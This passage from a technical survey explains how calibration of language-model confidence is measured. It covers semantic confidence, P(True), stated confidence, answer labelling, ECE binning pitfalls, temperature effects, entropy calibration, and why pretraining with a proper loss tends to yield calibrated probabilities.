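If "It's Paris" has three tokens and "The capital is Paris" has four, their scores are 0.67 and 0.62, while the one-token reply "Paris" stays at 0.50. The reply that the model writes most often now has the lowest score. The scores also add up to 1.79, although the probabilities of three different replies cannot total more than 1. Predictable words cause part of these distortions. After "The capital", the word "is" may be almost certain, and it raises the average even though it has no bearing on whether Paris is the right city.

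### Probabilities of meanings

A collapsing function solves the problem of wording by mapping every text to a meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write it as $B$. It takes a question $x$ and a reply $z$ and returns one of a finite number of classes. The probability of a class $k$ is the total probability of the replies in it, and semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class:

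$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x), \qquad c_{\text{sem}} = \max_k \pi(k)$$

For the capital of France, this gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.95. On the 100 similar questions, confidence and accuracy are now both 0.95, so ECE falls from 0.45 to zero even though the model and its answers are the same.

The result depends on which differences the function ignores.

| Collapsing function | Largest class | Probability |
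|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Paris" | 0.50 |
| City named | Paris | 0.95 |
| Country in which the city lies | France | 1.00 |

The reference answer goes through the same function, so the third version would also count "Lyon" as correct. Confidence and accuracy would both be 100%, and a model that could not distinguish Paris from Lyon would look perfectly calibrated. Real cases are less extreme, but it can be hard to decide which answers to treat as the same. If 60% of a model's replies date the fall of the Bastille to "1789" and the rest to "14 July 1789", its semantic confidence is 0.60 or 1.00, depending on whether the function treats the two as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model may be calibrated for some collapsing functions and not for others.

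For mathematics with short or step-by-step replies, they extracted the final answer with simple text rules. For most other replies, a second language model reduced each to a short answer and then judged which answers were equivalent, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a grouping prompt that counts "I think it's Jupiter" as the same answer as "Jupiter". Under such a rule, doubt expressed in the model's wording does not affect its semantic confidence.

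Researchers estimate semantic confidence by sampling because nobody can list every possible reply. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and used the share in the largest semantic class as the model's confidence. A lower temperature would usually raise that share. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares seven ways of assigning confidence to meanings, including this simple count.

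The count is also slightly too high on average, because the same samples both select the most frequent answer and measure its share. If a model is evenly split between two meanings, the true value is 0.50, but the more frequent meaning has an average share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this upward bias by picking the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. The answer picked is sometimes, by chance, not the model's most likely one. The change lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of five commercial models and three question sets, by at most 0.02.

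Semantic confidence measures agreement among a model's replies, and agreement can differ greatly from correctness. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic confidence of 1. When a question has many right answers, confidence can be low even though the model is usually right. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random is right about three times in four, yet its confidence in any particular number is 0.01.

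### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) puts the question of correctness to the model. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model the question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability of "True" from the next token. *Know When You're Wrong* uses "Yes" and "No" and renormalises over the two, which in terms of true and false is

$$c_{\text{P(True)}} = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid x, y, s)}{P(\text{True} \mid x, y, s)+P(\text{False} \mid x, y, s)}$$

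where $y$ is the proposed answer and $s$ is the request to judge it. If "True" has a probability of 0.68 and "False" has 0.12, the score is 0.85. The model needs only one extra token, and the wording of the answer no longer divides the probability.

P(True) depends on how well the model judges answers, which is a different task from producing them. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, when it was typically close to 50%, and that calibration improved with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on short-answer tasks.

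Two studies that both report P(True) may have computed it differently. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes one version that uses the probability of the token "True" and another that measures how often the model outputs "True" when asked repeatedly. The token probability can itself be computed in more than one way, because "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space can be different tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants.

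For stated confidence, the model writes a number and the researcher converts it to a 0-to-1 scale, so "99%" becomes 0.99. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompt the model for its best guess and the probability of that guess together. Stated confidence is available for any model that follows instructions, even if the company that runs it hides the token probabilities.

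The confidence a model states in its reply is sampled text, so it may differ between samples. Wang and colleagues averaged it over 50 replies. They entered 100% for any reply in which they could not find a number, which can raise the average but not lower it. If a model often omits the number, part of its measured overconfidence will come from this rule.

### Deciding which answers are correct

Differences in wording cause similar problems for the correctness label. Exact match accepts only the reference answer, so it would mark "It's Paris" wrong if the reference is "Paris". Some test sets, such as TriviaQA, list several accepted forms of each answer. A looser rule accepts a reply that contains the reference or is contained in it, but it would also accept "Paris or Lyon".

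Other methods score how similar the reply is to the reference and mark it right if the score reaches a threshold. One such score, ROUGE-L F1, counts words that appear in the same order in both texts, and combines the share of the reference that is matched with the share of the reply that is matched. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "The capital is Paris" contains all of it, but only one of the reply's four words matches, so the F1 is 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 marks the reply wrong and a threshold of 0.3 marks it right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 in earlier work. It also compares seven labelling methods with human judgements of 450 answers, and the methods that use a language model as the judge agreed best with people.

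Judging models still make mistakes, and their verdicts can change with the prompt or from one run to the next. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, recommend computing the evaluation metric separately for several judges and averaging the results. They also show that researchers can make a method look better by choosing how to label answers. Perplexity, which ranks answers just as length-normalised probability does, was among the three best methods in 12.5% of comparisons with averaged judges, but in 44% when they chose the labelling method most favourable to it.

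Programs and mathematical answers are easier to label, because a computer can run tests on the code or compare the final result with a known answer. Kadavath and colleagues labelled programs by running tests. Tests can miss bugs, so a program labelled correct may still be wrong.

Even random label errors can distort ECE. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer, and a judge gets 5% of the labels wrong regardless of the answer. The measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so ECE is 0.045 instead of zero and the model looks overconfident. At a confidence of 0.50, the same errors would cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that if the confidences stay the same, changing a given share of the labels changes ECE by no more than that share.

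A grading rule that is too strict also affects which score looks better. When Kim and Kang switched from the containment rule to exact match in 15 combinations of model and test set, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average. Stated confidence had been above accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule increased its error. The length-normalised probability, read after a plain question, had been below accuracy in 14 of them, and the drop brought accuracy closer to it. The comparison shifted in favour of the length-normalised probability in all 15 combinations, although the answers and both confidences were unchanged.

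Errors in correctness labels do more harm if they depend on something that also affects confidence. Sequence probability is usually lower for long replies, and ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark long replies wrong even if they are right. Together, these biases make low sequence probability look like a good predictor of error. Santilli and colleagues found that reply length, used alone as a measure of uncertainty, was competitive when labels were based on word overlap but ranked last when models judged the answers. They measured AUROC, but the same wrong labels would also affect ECE. A similar risk arises when the same model supplies the confidence and judges the answers.

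### Long answers that are partly right

A biography with nine correct claims and one false one is only partly correct. A strict rule labels the whole biography wrong, which suits a reader who needs every detail to be true. Another option is to give each claim its own confidence and label. If a calibrated model is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A stated confidence of 90% would then be accurate for each claim but 55 points too high for the whole biography.

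For longer responses, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends measuring confidence over claims or other units of meaning, but notes that checking claims and grouping them by meaning add errors. In a small check for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one researcher compared common labelling methods with their own judgement on 50 pairs of answers per test set. The methods seemed adequate for short answers, but long ones were much harder to label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also regard confidence and correctness for open-ended text as unsolved problems, so most ECE figures for language models come from questions with short, checkable answers.

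### Calibrated on one score but not on another

The choice of confidence score can reverse a comparison between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated than GPT-5.4 on stated confidence (an ECE of 0.203 against 0.515) but worse on semantic confidence (0.345 against 0.179). GPT-5.4 grouped and graded the answers of all five models in the study, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

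The scores can differ because they respond to different things. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that P(True) barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the model's answer, and changed mainly when a competing answer contradicted the model's. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the turn of the conversation rather than the evidence.

Even a single score can give conflicting results if the prompt changes. Kim and Kang measured the length-normalised probability of answers from five tuned models on four question sets, first with each answer placed after the plain question and then after its original prompt, which also asked for a probability. The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the plain question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original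 prompt. Average ECE was almost the same, 0.309 and 0.308, because ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

The plain question is a somewhat unfair test, since the model might have worded its answer differently in response to it. Still, the result suggests a risk in comparing models before and after tuning. If a researcher gives the base model a plain question and the tuned model detailed instructions, the difference in prompts alone could produce a large difference in confidence.

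Anyone who claims that preference tuning damaged calibration must therefore specify which score they used, because tuning can change one score without changing another. Suppose tuning only teaches the model in the opening example to answer in a single word, so that "Paris" now has a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" still has 0.05. Semantic confidence stays at 0.95, but sequence probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and its ECE on the 100 similar questions falls from 0.45 to zero. A researcher using sequence probability would report that tuning had repaired the model's calibration, while one using semantic confidence would report no change.

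## Problems in sorting token and sequence probabilities into bins

Binning works best when confidences are spread along the scale and each one estimates the chance that an answer is right. A language model's probabilities often meet neither condition, because they change with the length and format of an answer and may cluster at one end of the scale.

### Curves for single tokens

The easiest reliability diagram to make for a language model treats every next-token prediction as a separate answer. A researcher runs the model over existing text, takes the probability of the most likely next token as the confidence, and counts the prediction as right if the text continues with that token. A single page provides hundreds of data points, and nobody has to grade them.

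Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the last part of a long word or the comma after "However". Suppose 900 of 1,000 tokens are easy, and a model predicts them with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. The other 100 are factual details such as names and dates, which it predicts with 80% confidence but only 50% accuracy. If each group has its own bin, ECE is 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, even though the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the factual details.

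The proportions are invented, but easy tokens do seem to dominate. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) found that most tokens in the training data it examined had low entropy, meaning that the model put almost all its probability on one continuation. That data included step-by-step solutions.

A token-level curve also measures whether predictions match a text, not whether they are true. If a web page repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the prediction "Moon" counts as right. If the page has "begin" and the model gives "start" the highest probability, the prediction counts as wrong, even though either word would fit. Preference tuning can make this problem worse because it changes a model's style, so a tuned model may predict the wording of a web page less well without having lost any knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues consider next-token calibration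 meaningful in settings such as multiple-choice tests, where one token is the whole response.

### Long answers and low probabilities

Sequence probability covers the whole answer, but it shrinks as the answer gets longer. The table shows answers whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, under the assumption that 90% of the answers are right at every length.

| Tokens | Sequence probability | Bin, out of ten of equal width | Gap to accuracy |
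|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.89 |

Long answers fall into the lowest bins regardless of their quality. The horizontal axis of the reliability diagram then mostly reflects length, and the model looks severely underconfident.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the effect of output length on uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B. They normalised length and uncertainty and fitted a straight line to each data set. On five sets of translations into English, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, with slopes between 0.33 and 0.52. Translation quality hardly depended on length. Its slopes on three automatic measures were mostly below 0.1 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.18.

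In other tasks, longer answers are less accurate. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics fell as answers got longer, with a slope of −0.28, probably because harder problems need more steps. *TokUR* (2025) reports that length alone was a competitive signal of faulty reasoning on three sets of mathematics problems, and that removing the effect of length made two token-based scores worse at finding errors. The shrinkage of sequence probability with length can therefore help to rank answers, but a confidence of 0.12 is still miscalibrated for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

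For translation, Vashurin and colleagues propose subtracting the fitted line, so that an answer's score shows whether it is more or less uncertain than is typical for its length. This made sequence probability better at identifying poor translations, by an average of 0.09 to 0.18 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, depending on how they measured quality. However, the corrected score can be negative, so a researcher would have to convert it into a probability before computing ECE.

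### Geometric means and wordy answers

The more common remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also called length-normalised probability. It keeps long answers from getting very low scores just because they are long. However, as *MARS* (2024) notes, these scores do not correspond to an actual probability distribution, so there is no particular reason to expect them to match accuracy.

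The most serious distortion arises when one token determines whether the answer is right. Suppose a model has to name a city, and the first token identifies it. The model gives that token a probability of 0.3 and is right 30% of the time. Every later token is routine phrasing with a probability of 0.99.

| Tokens in the answer | Product | Geometric mean | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
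| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The geometric mean is perfectly calibrated for one-word answers and overconfident by 0.65 for 30-token answers, although the model's uncertainty about the city is the same in both cases. The product is much better calibrated here because the extra tokens are almost certain, but it is poorly calibrated when the phrasing is unpredictable.

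This reversal is milder in real data. On the same five sets of translations, Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean, fell with length, with slopes of −0.05 to −0.08. Length normalisation had overcorrected, but the remaining effect was much smaller than the original. Whether to normalise may matter little for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports only minor and inconsistent changes from normalising its uncertainty score on short answers to questions about images.

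Comparisons before and after tuning are especially prone to this problem because tuning often changes how much a model writes. If the tuned model answers in full sentences, the geometric mean of its token probabilities can rise even though the probability of the token that determines the answer stays the same. A study can guard against this by requiring the same answer format from both models, or by calculating the probability only from the tokens that name the answer.

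### Scores that crowd near 1

Tuned models often give a large share of their answers a confidence close to 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on factual questions. The share of answers whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95 rose in every pair. It went from 11.1% to 24.7% for Mistral-7B and from 13.0% to 39.5% for Qwen3-14B.

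Crowding can be much more extreme when a model makes a yes-or-no judgement. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested models on whether a report contained an error, and nearly all their probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The ECE, computed with ten equal-width bins, therefore depended mostly on whether these extreme predictions were right.

Neither of the usual binning schemes copes well with such data. Consider 100 answers from an imaginary tuned model, of which 73 are right.

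| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

Five equal-width bins and five equal-mass bins divide these answers very differently.

| Scheme | Confidences in the bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
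| | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | – | – | – |
| | 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| | 0.8 to 1 | 90 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Equal mass | 0.35 to 0.95 | 20 | 0.725 | 0.65 | 0.075 |
| | 0.97 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| | 0.98 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| | 0.99 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| | 0.998 | 20 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

ECE is 0.22 with equal-width bins and 0.20 with equal-mass bins. Only one point in the equal-width diagram rests on more than five answers. The equal-mass diagram has five points based on 20 answers each, but four of them lie between 0.97 and 0.998, where they would be hard to tell apart on a plot. The accuracies of these four range from 70% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain, because the accuracy of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The remaining bin covers 0.35 to 0.95, so underconfidence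 at 0.35 and 0.65 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.95.

A confidence of 0.97 implies one error in 33 answers and 0.998 implies one in 500, a difference that could matter a great deal to an operator who automates thousands of decisions. But checking whether a model's confidence is accurate at that level would take far more than 20 answers per bin. With a small test set, when a model's confidences are crowded together, ECE adds little to the difference between average confidence and accuracy. In this example, the average confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.73, a difference of 0.20.

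### Confidence from a limited number of samples

Semantic confidence takes only discrete values, such as multiples of 0.1 when there are ten samples. Token probabilities are much finer-grained. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%, whereas the confidences models stated in words often were.

When confidence is the share of ten samples that agree, every possible value lies exactly on the edge of one of ten equal-width bins, so ECE depends on how the software assigns edge values. Suppose nine of ten samples agree on each of 50 questions, and the model gets all 50 right. On another 50 questions, all ten samples agree, and the model gets 45 right. The model is underconfident by 0.10 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second. ECE is zero if the top bin includes both 0.9 and 1.0, because the gaps cancel, but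 it is 0.10 if 0.9 belongs to the bin below.

Some steps may also be almost empty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. All ten were right for 48.2% of the questions and none were right for 36.5%, which left an average of 34 questions for each of the nine counts in between. The distribution of semantic confidence could look different, because these are counts of correct answers, and ten wrong answers need not agree with one another. Still, a curve drawn from data like these would be reliable at both ends and noisy in the middle.

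Sampling error also moves questions from one bin to another. If the true share of the most common answer is 0.8, an estimate from ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.13, and one from 50 samples has a standard deviation of 0.06. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, simulated this effect using 100 samples per question for smaller models and 20 for the largest. It treated the observed shares as the true ones and drew smaller samples from them at random. ECE fell and AUROC rose as the number of samples grew, but both improved little beyond 10 to 20 samples.

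Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models, using subsets of the 50 answers collected per question. With the ordinary count, which overstates confidence, ECE started too high with ten samples and fell as samples were added. Their split-sample alternative gave an ECE that started too low and rose toward the same limit. On questions where the two leading answers were close, the difference between the methods was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it took about four times as many samples.

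The overstatement is larger when the leading answers are close, so it should inflate the estimated confidence of a base model with varied answers more than that of a tuned model that nearly always gives the same answer. A study with few samples may therefore understate how much tuning increased confidence.

### Sampling temperature

Semantic confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model can give three one-token answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and its most likely answer is right on 60 of 100 similar questions.

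| Temperature | Share of the most likely answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The most likely answer and its accuracy are the same in every row. This model would appear overconfident in a study that samples at a temperature of 0.7, but perfectly calibrated in one that samples at 1. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, has a similar effect. With a threshold of 0.9, it would remove the third answer and raise the share of the first to 0.67.

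Developers often recommend a temperature below 1 for everyday use, so measuring calibration at that setting can be reasonable when studying how the product behaves. A comparison of the model's probabilities before and after training should use the same temperature for both, and temperature 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The floor in multiple-choice tests

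In a test with four options, the probabilities of the four letters add up to 1 after renormalisation, so the largest is at least 0.25. With ten equal-width bins, the two lowest are therefore always empty, and only the upper half of the third is in use.

The floor also limits how low the measured error can go. If a model gets only 15% of a set of four-option trick questions right, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 0.10, even if it spreads its probability evenly. The floor is 0.5 for true-or-false questions and 0.1 for questions with ten options, so ECE figures from tests with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. Free text has no such floor. A model that knows nothing about a question might give its best guess a sequence probability of 0.02 in free text but 0.25 when it has to choose a letter.

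### Entropy calibration

A different approach avoids bins and correctness labels altogether. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare how unpredictable a model's own text is to the model with how unpredictable human text is to it:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \text{model}}\big[-\log p(\hat y \mid x)\big], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

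A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy $H$ of its text equals its log loss $L$ on human text that continues the same prompt. Entropy below the log loss indicates overconfidence, and the model's text tends to be repetitive, while entropy above it indicates underconfidence, and the text tends to be incoherent.

Suppose only two words can come next, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If people choose the first word 90% of the time, the log loss is also 0.33. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the log loss is 0.76, and the model is overconfident by 0.44.

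A model can be entropy calibrated without being informative. For example, a model that gives each of two possible words a probability of 0.5 has an entropy and a log loss of 0.69 whatever people write. Cao and colleagues also compare averages over all prompts, so overconfidence on some prompts can cancel underconfidence on others. And because the measure uses human text as its standard, it does not directly test whether statements are true.

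The study tested four families of base models, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. The models continued 5,000 examples from each source for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy was too high, and the excess grew as the text got longer. This is probably because a model's own output becomes its input during generation, so one odd token makes the next one harder to predict. On average, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the error by only about 11% for the articles and stories, but by about half for code.

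Cao and colleagues then compared the base models of three families with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning lowered entropy and raised the log loss. For Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, tuning reduced the calibration error, although the largest models ended up with too little entropy. For Llama 3, tuning appeared to increase the error, but the researchers suspect a fault in the software's tokenization. The released versions combine SFT with preference tuning, so the comparison does not show which stage was responsible. Lowering the temperature of a base model also reduced entropy and raised the log loss.

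This error can fall while ECE rises, partly because base models have too much entropy in long passages, but many are already close to calibrated on short factual questions. Sharpening their probabilities therefore reduces this error in long passages but makes those already close to calibrated overconfident on short questions.

Entropy error and ECE also respond to different things. Most of the entropy in a long passage may come from the many ways to phrase it, and tuning can reduce that variety without affecting the probability the model assigns to a date or a name, which is what ECE for factual answers depends on. Finally, the entropy error can shrink because the model has become worse at predicting human text. If entropy falls from 3.0 to 2.7 and log loss rises from 2.5 to 2.7, the error falls from 0.5 to zero, but two fifths of that drop comes from the higher loss.

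### Settings needed to interpret a published curve

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that researchers rarely justify their binning choices, and ask them to state which kind of confidence each evaluation tests. Nakkiran and colleagues provide a good example of full reporting.

| Setting | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Semantic confidence |
| Prompt | Five worked examples, in the style of reply they wanted |
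| Style of reply | A word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning |
| Sampling | 50 replies per question at temperature 1 |
| Questions | 10,000 from each data set, or all of them if there were fewer |
| Exclusions | Replies of more than about 15 characters when a mathematics prompt asked for the answer alone |
| Error measure | SmoothECE with a fixed width of 0.05 |
| Spread of confidences | Separate histograms for right and wrong answers under each diagram |

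They fixed the smoothing width instead of setting it automatically, to make their figures easier to compare with an ECE computed with bins 0.05 wide. The histograms are especially useful because they show whether a point on the curve is based on five answers or 5,000.

Researchers who plot calibration curves from token or sequence probabilities also need to report whether they normalised for length, how long the answers were before and after tuning, and, if they binned the results, how many bins they used and how they placed the edges. For multiple-choice tests, they should also report the number of options and which token stood for each letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares letters with and without a leading space across 15 models, testing for differences in both ECE and accuracy.

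## Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and nothing in the procedure measures whether its answers are calibrated. Even so, base models are often fairly well calibrated on questions. The usual explanation has three premises:

1. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving every continuation its true probability.
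2. If a model is miscalibrated, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its loss.
3. Training finds adjustments that are simple and lower the loss.

If all three claims hold, a trained model should be roughly calibrated on data like its training data. The claims about the loss have mathematical proofs. Most of the doubt concerns the claim that training finds the adjustments, which is about how neural networks learn.

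### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it a probability $p$, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is zero only when $p = q$. When $q = 0.6$, the loss is 0.696 at a confidence of $p = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $p = 0.6$. The model could therefore reduce its loss by 0.023 per question by lowering its confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, without learning anything new about any question.

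*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for yes-or-no predictions. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule that replaces each confidence with another number would lower its expected loss. For example, if the answers given 0.7 confidence are right only 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the expected loss. If they are right 70% of the time, no replacement lowers it, because the loss is proper.

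This condition is much weaker than making the best possible predictions, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence meets it if that confidence equals its accuracy.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They consider only corrections that change gradually with confidence, and they measure miscalibration with a metric related to SmoothECE. For squared loss, the square of this calibration error is at most the amount by which such corrections could lower the loss. If they could lower the loss by at most 0.0001, for example, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

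Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a version for whole texts that uses a single adjustment. They take every text whose probability under the model is above a threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss is the difference between the total probability the model gives to those texts and their share of the training distribution. If the model gives them 50% and their share is 45%, the slope is 0.05, and a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. The slope measures calibration at only one threshold, so a small slope guarantees less than a low ECE would.

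### Whether training finds the adjustment

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration if the model cannot make the necessary adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In their example, two classes are equally common, with one spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a scale and the other between −1 and 3. The chance of each class is exactly 50% between −1 and 1, and outside that range the class is certain. The S-shaped curve that minimises the proper loss rises steadily through the middle instead of staying flat, so it is badly miscalibrated.

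Neural networks are more flexible, and a few extra layers can compute a gentle adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to expect that trained networks already include such adjustments. Developers of leading models would probably have noticed if adding a few layers and training for longer easily improved them. The training algorithm may also find it easy to get from a network to its adjusted version. Finally, they prove that calibration follows if training minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity, provided that adjusting the output adds little to the penalty. The claim that ordinary training behaves like this is a hypothesis.

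The adjustment must also lower the loss on new data, not just on the training examples. Older image classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so high confidence kept lowering their training loss even when it raised the loss on new images. Large language models are often trained on each passage only once, so their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

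Some studies of longer training fit this account. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that early versions of image classifiers and language models were better calibrated than later ones, and that further training or fine-tuning added little accuracy. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, found that confidence kept rising during training whether or not the predictions were correct. They concluded that the models do not learn to be calibrated, which they noted somewhat contradicts the view that pretraining improves calibration. Overfitting may explain both results. If so, a proper loss keeps a model calibrated only while the model is still improving on new data.

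### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far covers predictions with a fixed set of outcomes, such as the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled replies that have the most common meaning. The argument applies less obviously here because the pretraining loss never groups replies by meaning.

They consider adjustments that treat all wordings of the most frequent answer alike. If $c$ is the semantic confidence, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each of these wordings by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The function $\tau$ can take any value between −1 and 1 at each confidence level. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss.

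Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has a semantic confidence of 70% in Canberra. On 100 questions with the same pattern of probabilities, its most frequent answer is right 60 times. A factor of 0.643 brings its confidence down to 60%.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.343 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.257 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.10 | 0.133 |

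The loss rises by 0.154 on the 60 questions where the reference answer has the most frequent meaning and falls by 0.288 on the other 40, so the average falls by 0.023. This matches the two-outcome calculation because the adjustment does not change the relative probabilities of different wordings of an answer.

The proof uses the slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$. At each confidence level, this slope equals confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.10 here. If the slope is not zero, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no adjustment of any size lowers it if the slope is zero. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

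### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem alone does not show that pretraining produces a model with no such adjustments left to make. Showing this requires two more steps, which have weaker support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to having no loss-lowering adjustment in the family | Proof |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned, loss-lowering adjustment unused | Assumption, with a proof of a similar result for idealised training |
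| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Proof that a small addition to the model could compute them, but not that training would learn them |

The condition about predicting its own answers arises because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probabilities of the tokens that lead there. The required change to each possible next token is

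$$p'(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g\big]$$

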